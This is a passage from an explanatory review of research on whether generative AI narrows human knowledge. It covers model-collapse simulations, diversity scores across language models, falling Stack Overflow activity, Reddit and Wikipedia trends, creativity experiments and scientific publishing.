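In each round, a model answered the question ten times from a set of documents. The researchers then had it expand one or more of these answers into online articles, without changing the content, and added the articles to the documents for the next round. They counted a list question as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things, and any other question as collapsed when every pair of answers they compared were paraphrases. Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. Answers did not collapse in a control test without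 the model's own articles.

In the most realistic version, a search tool chose passages from a pool that still contained the original documents. In the largest such test, which used 742 list questions, the collapsed share rose from 7% to 74%. In one analysis, GPT-5.2 also cited 39% of its own articles, compared with 9% of other AI-written documents and 7% of human-written ones. Better writing explained only part of this gap, since among documents with top marks for relevance, organisation and directness, the model still cited its own almost three times as often as the others.

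Rare items dropped out most often, but 7% to 10% of the items that had appeared in every answer at the start also disappeared. This differs from Peterson's simulation, in which AI always removes the tails. Each run became uniform, but nine runs of the Twitch question ended with different sets of names, so chance helped determine which answer remained.

These simulations added no new human-written articles as they ran, whereas people keep adding them to the real web. Search companies may also filter out near-duplicates. In June 2026 a detector classified 43% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for these questions as AI-generated, up from 39% in January, but the researchers couldn't tell which pages came from ChatGPT's own answers. The study therefore shows that this kind of collapse could happen, but it doesn't show that it is already under way.

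### How varied are the answers?

Epistemic diversity is the variety of claims about the world in a set of texts. Peterson assumed in his simulation how much AI leaves out, but his 2024 preprint also included a small test of real models. He asked them what philosophers say human well-being depends on, and counted mentions of 2,693 philosophers and schools of thought in the answers. He then calculated the evenness of these mentions, which is 1 when every name is equally common and 0 when only one name appears.

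Answers to the plain question scored 0.55 on average, and adding the word "diverse" did not raise the score. Asking about one region at a time, such as China or the Islamic world, raised it to 0.86. So the models could name many more thinkers than they usually did. But Peterson's list of 34 regions supplied some of the variety, and an ordinary user would have to think to ask this way.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, ran a far larger test on 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, released between late 2022 and 2025. They chose 155 topics, of which 30 were general, such as nuclear weapons, and the rest were people and events from 12 countries. For each topic they used 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay, and they ran every model with and without retrieval, which produced 1.7 million responses.

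A language model split the responses into 70 million separate claims. Software then put two claims in the same group if each implied the other, so that different wordings of one fact counted once. Wright and colleagues measured the variety of these groups with Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use for species:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. If a model makes 1,000 different claims equally often, D is 1,000. If it makes ten different claims, but one accounts for 91% of the total and the others for 1% each, D is only about 1.65. D is the effective number of equally common claims, so doubling it means doubling the variety. On this scale, Peterson's evenness of 0.55 corresponds to about 77 equally common names and 0.86 to about 890, so the improvement is much bigger than it looks from his own figures.

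Wright and colleagues estimated how complete each sample of claims was and trimmed the more complete ones to match the least complete. Samples of equal size would have made the comparison unfair, because a few thousand claims may cover nearly everything a repetitive model produces but miss many of a more varied model's rare claims.

### Twenty-seven models against web search

Diversity rose with newer releases in every family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This counts against the idea that models' answers narrow steadily with each release. But every model scored lower than a simple web search, for which Wright and colleagues used up to 40 top Google results per topic. The search results scored 3,110, which is 18.7% higher than the 2,621 scored by GPT-5, the most diverse model. The true gap is larger, because the search sample was less complete than the models' samples.

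Most models were much further behind. Without retrieval, the average score was about 940, less than a third of the score for search. People who switch from search to a chatbot may therefore have access to fewer claims, even as chatbots improve.

Retrieval raised a model's score by about 660 points on average. Like Peterson, Wright and colleagues recommend it for this reason, as long as AI text does not fill the documents that models retrieve.

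Larger models gave less varied answers, with small models scoring about 220 points higher than medium-sized ones and large models about 190 points lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so keep returning to the same material. Small models may also score higher because they make more mistakes, since the measure counts false claims as well as true ones. The study didn't test accuracy, so it can't show how much of the variety came from errors.

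Retrieval helped more with topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than with those from most of the other countries. The searches came from a US location. Retrieval helped most where the search results were varied.

Wright and colleagues matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages to see whose knowledge the models reflected. The models reproduced significantly more of the English material for five of the eight countries compared, and they did not favour the local version for any of them. The prompts were in English, so someone asking in Japanese or Arabic might get different results, but an English speaker who asks about another country will mostly learn what English sources report about it.

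The test also left out obscure subjects, which matter most to Peterson, because every topic needed a reasonably developed English Wikipedia article. The scores cover the combined answers to 200 prompts, but a user normally reads one answer, and few people read 40 search results. The comparison therefore describes what each source offers a whole population more than what one person learns. The newest model in the test was GPT-5, from 2025.

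### Models from early 2026

Peter and colleagues included four newer or low-cost models in a test on climate change: Claude Haiku, GPT-5 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4. They used 64 wordings, 50 times each, to ask for the best or most promising solution, and sorted the answers into 48 topics. The four models gave more varied answers than large open models of the previous generation, but no more varied than small ones. Their answers nearly always mentioned renewable energy and rarely mentioned alternative economic systems.

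Peter and colleagues could compare the open models before and after post-training. They report that the odds of renewable energy appearing in an answer were up to about 45 times higher for large post-trained models than for small models without post-training. If a model mentioned renewables in 20% of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that to about 92%, which is less than five times as often.

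On some topics, the trend differed between models. For example, post-training made the open models less likely to mention nuclear power, but the four newer models mentioned it much more often. Telling these models to brainstorm before answering made their answers more varied, but barely increased how often they brought up the topics they had mentioned least. ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate questions, kept the widest range of answers. However, the main prompts asked for a solution in one sentence, so they measure a model's most likely answer more than the number of answers it could give.

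## Studies of people, public forums and science

Tests on models show what people are offered, but not whether they then know or learn less. The longest record of what people do comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, counted its weekly posts from January 2022 to May 2023. They compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics, and two were programming forums in Russian and Chinese, because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China.

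The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack Overflow, so that a holiday or slow month affecting all of them cancels out. Over the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posting on Stack Overflow was on average 15% lower than expected from the comparison sites. By late April 2023, the gap had reached about 25%.

That figure covers questions and answers together, although Kallel and El Louadi describe it as a fall in questions. Questions alone fell by about 10% on average, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Answers, where people pass on what they know, must therefore have fallen more. Users with 1 to 100 earlier posts cut their posting by a little over a fifth, and those with more than 100 by about 15%. The votes that posts received hardly changed, which suggests that ChatGPT was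 not just replacing bad questions. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, used another method and found a fall of roughly 20% within 15 weeks.

The main weakness of the comparison is that it counts anything that affected only Stack Overflow as an effect of ChatGPT. Developers interviewed in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* complain of years of overzealous moderation, and weekly posts had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. But weekly posts then fell to 40,000 in six months, whereas they had previously fallen by only about 7,000 a year.

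In September 2026, Stack Overflow received 969 new questions. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), a German trade report based on the site's public data, gives 207,169 for the peak in March 2014 and 109,120 for November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Nearly half of the fall therefore came before ChatGPT. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the rest is due to AI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues stopped comparing Stack Overflow with other sites in mid-2023 because better models, some of them available in Russia and China, were reaching those sites' users too.

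### Which questions disappeared

Little knowledge would be lost if the only questions people stopped posting were ones that Stack Overflow had already answered. But duplicates made up only about 3% of posts, according to an estimate cited by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, so they can't explain much of the early fall. A drop in easy questions is a more plausible explanation. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey of developers, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), 64% said they visited the site less often for simple questions.

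Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had a language model grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Share also shifted from topics that were common before ChatGPT to those that were rare. In Peterson's simulation, public knowledge shifts the opposite way, from the tails of the distribution to the middle.

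The share of advanced Python questions more than tripled, but their number may still have fallen. KIberblick's figures imply that the whole site received about 96% fewer questions in December 2025 than in November 2022. If Python questions fell at the same rate, the number of advanced ones dropped by about 86%. Han and colleagues conclude that complex and uncommon knowledge "persists", but it would be more accurate to say that it is declining more slowly. They also checked their grading only against the 124 questions, out of 324, on which four human annotators agreed, so the check left out the questions that people found hard to grade.

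The people who answer have changed as well. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) sorted users by what they did in the year before ChatGPT and followed them for another year. Those who had mostly asked questions now asked fewer and answered more. Their answers grew more like ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. Those who had mostly answered gave fewer answers, but their own questions were more often about new topics. This shift in effort could weaken the economic model's mechanism.

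Kim and colleagues had no outside comparison group, which makes it harder to separate ChatGPT's effect from changes already under way. On a smaller site, a forum for the Ethereum blockchain, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). But the share of accepted answers that came from the forum's most reputable users had already dropped from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022. A study that started in 2022 could easily have attributed this earlier loss of experts to ChatGPT.

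### Reddit and Wikipedia

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) provides evidence against a general decline in asking other people for help. It compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law, medicine and money, with 90 hobby communities, such as knitting. From December 2021 to May 2022 and the same months a year later, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts did not increase enough to hide a fall as large as the 8.3% that an earlier study had reported for Reddit.

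Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found "effects" as large as the published ones. Different types of community had been diverging all along. Posts in communities for idle curiosity, for example, fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been falling at about that rate. The early estimates for Stack Overflow are open to the same doubt, because its comparison sites differ from it in many ways besides access to ChatGPT. The later near-disappearance of questions on Stack Overflow is much harder to explain by earlier trends. Ibrahim and Zaki's main comparison ends six months after ChatGPT's release, when many people had not yet started using it.

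On Wikipedia, the change in reading is clearer than the change in editing. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) took 2,206 popular, recently created articles and asked GPT-3.5 to write an encyclopedia entry under each title. They compared the half that most resembled GPT-3.5's versions, for which they expected ChatGPT to be a better substitute, with the other half. Among articles up to six months old, the more similar ones lost about 29,000 views a month relative to the others. They also lost about seven edits a month by the same comparison, but that result was not significant at the 5% level, and the estimated effect on edits to older articles was close to zero.

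The word "lost" could mislead here, because activity on the imitable articles hardly changed. The gap opened mainly because the other articles gained readers and edits. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the articles it could not imitate may well have covered more recent events, which can attract readers for reasons unrelated to AI. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* cites the Wikipedia study, which Acemoglu and Ozdaglar co-wrote with others, as a sign of less reading and less writing where ChatGPT is a good substitute. The study supports the claim about reading much better than the claim about writing.

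Wikipedia has declined much less than Stack Overflow. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that page views by humans had fallen by roughly 8% in a year, and named AI answers and social media among the causes. Page views measure reading, so this figure doesn't show whether fewer people are writing articles.

### When reasoning moves to private chats

A programmer who works through a bug with a chatbot may learn as much as one who posts it on Stack Overflow, but the next person with the same bug will not find the conversation. A count of public posts reflects both how much people learn (E in the economic model) and how much of that learning reaches others (λ). A fall in either shrinks the stock of general knowledge. Better sharing would repair a fall in λ, but a fall in E calls for giving people a reason to learn again.

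Some of the discussion that leaves Stack Overflow stays public. One developer told ITPro that discussion of particular software packages now takes place on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. That move can't fully explain the decline on Stack Overflow, because public participation seems to be weakening on GitHub too. *Coding Alone?*, a study that followed the same people over time, found that how much they produced had become less closely linked to how much they took part in public reviews and comments. Their contact with new people and other projects also declined, though more moderately. Kallel and El Louadi note that reasoning may also have moved to company wikis, and argue that counts from a single platform can't show whether it has been lost or has moved elsewhere.

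AI companies may also learn from the private chats and pass the lessons on to other users through their systems, so the knowledge would still be pooled in the model's terms. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that it would belong to the company, and nobody outside could read, correct or build on the original exchange.

### Experiments on the variety of ideas

Unlike forum data, experiments can show whether AI makes people's ideas more alike, because researchers decide at random who gets AI. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some wrote unaided, some could ask GPT-4 for one starting idea, and some could ask for up to five. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative and enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained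 most. But the stories written with AI ideas were also roughly a tenth more similar to one another than the unaided ones.

Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. More than 800 people from over 40 countries looked at example ideas and then thought of a new use for an everyday object. The examples came from earlier participants in the same group, and in some groups ChatGPT supplied a few or many of them. Since each person's idea could become an example for the next, the experiment could detect effects that build over time. A few AI examples made no difference, but many made the group's ideas more varied, without making individual ideas more creative.

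The two results are compatible because the comparison groups were doing different things. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers started from their own ideas, so AI replaced hundreds of separate starting points with one model's suggestions. Ashkinaze and colleagues' comparison group was already looking at other people's ideas, which can make a group repeat itself, and AI added some from outside the group. So whether AI narrows a group's ideas depends partly on what people would have consulted without it. In both experiments the task was brief and the researchers controlled how people saw the AI's ideas, whereas real users choose their own prompts and can argue with the answers.

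A loss of variety would be more worrying if it lasted after people stopped using the chatbot. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, had 61 students do creative tasks over a week, some with ChatGPT and some without, and tested them again after 30 days. Without ChatGPT, the students who had used it returned to their starting level of creativity, but their ideas remained more alike. A study this small, done at one point in the technology's history, is weak evidence for a general rule, though a narrowing of habits would produce the same result.

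In the best-known experiment of 2025, Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of people writing essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or unaided, and also withdrew the AI at the end. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* reports that the essays written with ChatGPT were much more alike than the others. Kallel and El Louadi report that most of the chatbot users could not quote from their own essays, and that they later did worse without AI than people who had never used it. However, only 18 of the 54 participants took part in that last test, and neuroscientists dispute whether lower connectivity between brain regions means impaired thinking.

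### Scientists who use AI

Science allows a larger test because researchers leave a public record of what they study and read. Hao, Xu and colleagues searched 41.3 million natural science papers for research that used AI (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, *Nature*, 2026). Scientists who did such research published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. But AI use was associated with a 4.6% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement among scientists with one another's work. Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

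Kusumegi and colleagues, in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*, 2025), seem to show AI broadening rather than narrowing the work that scientists draw on. They looked for traces of language models in the text of about two million preprints and compared researchers who had started using the models with those who had not. The adopters produced more papers and cited more varied work, including more books and more recent and less-cited research. Visitors who reached papers through Bing after it added an AI chat feature also found newer work and more books than those who came through Google.

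Hao and colleagues cover several decades and mostly count AI used as a research instrument, such as a program that classifies images or predicts the shape of a protein, while Kusumegi and colleagues cover language models used for writing and searching. A biologist could cite more obscure books than before and still work on the same data-rich proteins as everyone else. Even if each scientist reads a variety of work, there may be little variety across science, since a chatbot could send thousands of authors to the same little-known paper.

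Neither study assigned AI at random. Hao and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of AI from differences in which scientists adopt it and which problems suit it. If AI use and ambitious scientists are both more common in data-rich fields, AI users' topics would look narrower and their careers more successful even if AI caused neither. Kusumegi and colleagues can compare authors before and after adoption, which removes fixed differences between people. But someone may start using a chatbot because they are moving into a new field, where they would cite new references anyway. Their method also misses authors who edit out the model's style.

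### Which claims the findings bear on

The evidence is mixed on Peterson's claim, which concerns the range of knowledge people reach and think worth seeking. The narrower spread of scientific topics fits the claim best, because it concerns what a whole community investigates. The more varied references count against it, as does the growing share of rare topics on Stack Overflow. The experiments on stories and brainstorming show that AI can make a group's ideas more or less varied, but they study what people invent rather than what they know, and none tests whether people came to value unfamiliar knowledge less.

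The fall in answers on Stack Overflow is the most relevant finding for the claim that people stop renewing shared knowledge, followed by weaker public participation on GitHub. Both show less sharing, which is only part of the mechanism, and the steady flow of questions on Reddit suggests that sharing doesn't decline everywhere. Wikipedia page views, brain connectivity during essay writing and the number of papers a scientist publishes are not direct evidence on either claim. People can read an encyclopedia less and still know as much, and a scientist can publish more without adding to what the field knows.

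### How to measure effort elasticity

None of these studies estimates the effort elasticity, which must exceed 4 in the basic economic model for knowledge to collapse completely. They measure changes in posts, ideas or papers after AI arrived, but not how much AI reduced the reward for learning. Even assuming that posting tracks effort, a 25% fall in posting could mean an elasticity of 1 if the reward fell by about 25%, or about 5 if it fell by 6%.

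Researchers could estimate the elasticity from the staggered rollouts that Kallel and El Louadi propose to study, but they would also have to measure the reward, for example by testing how much an extra hour of study improves people's decisions with and without the assistant. More directly, a hospital or software firm could vary the reward itself by offering trainees bonuses of randomly chosen sizes for good decisions, then record how much longer they study when the bonus is larger.

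The researchers should also measure what the trainees contribute to others, perhaps by testing whether their shared notes help colleagues with new cases. The model's more general threshold for effort, 4/β, is equivalent to requiring that contributions respond to the reward with an elasticity above 4. One experiment could therefore measure that elasticity without estimating β separately.

Kallel and El Louadi list several problems that would apply here too. Without access to private chats and internal documents, the researchers would mistake contributions that had moved there for contributions that had been lost. They would have to count people who stop contributing altogether as well as those who contribute less, because Kallel and El Louadi think departures matter more for collapse. A few months of bonuses would show only the short-run response, while the model's outcome depends on how people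 behave after their training, professional norms and employers have adjusted to AI.
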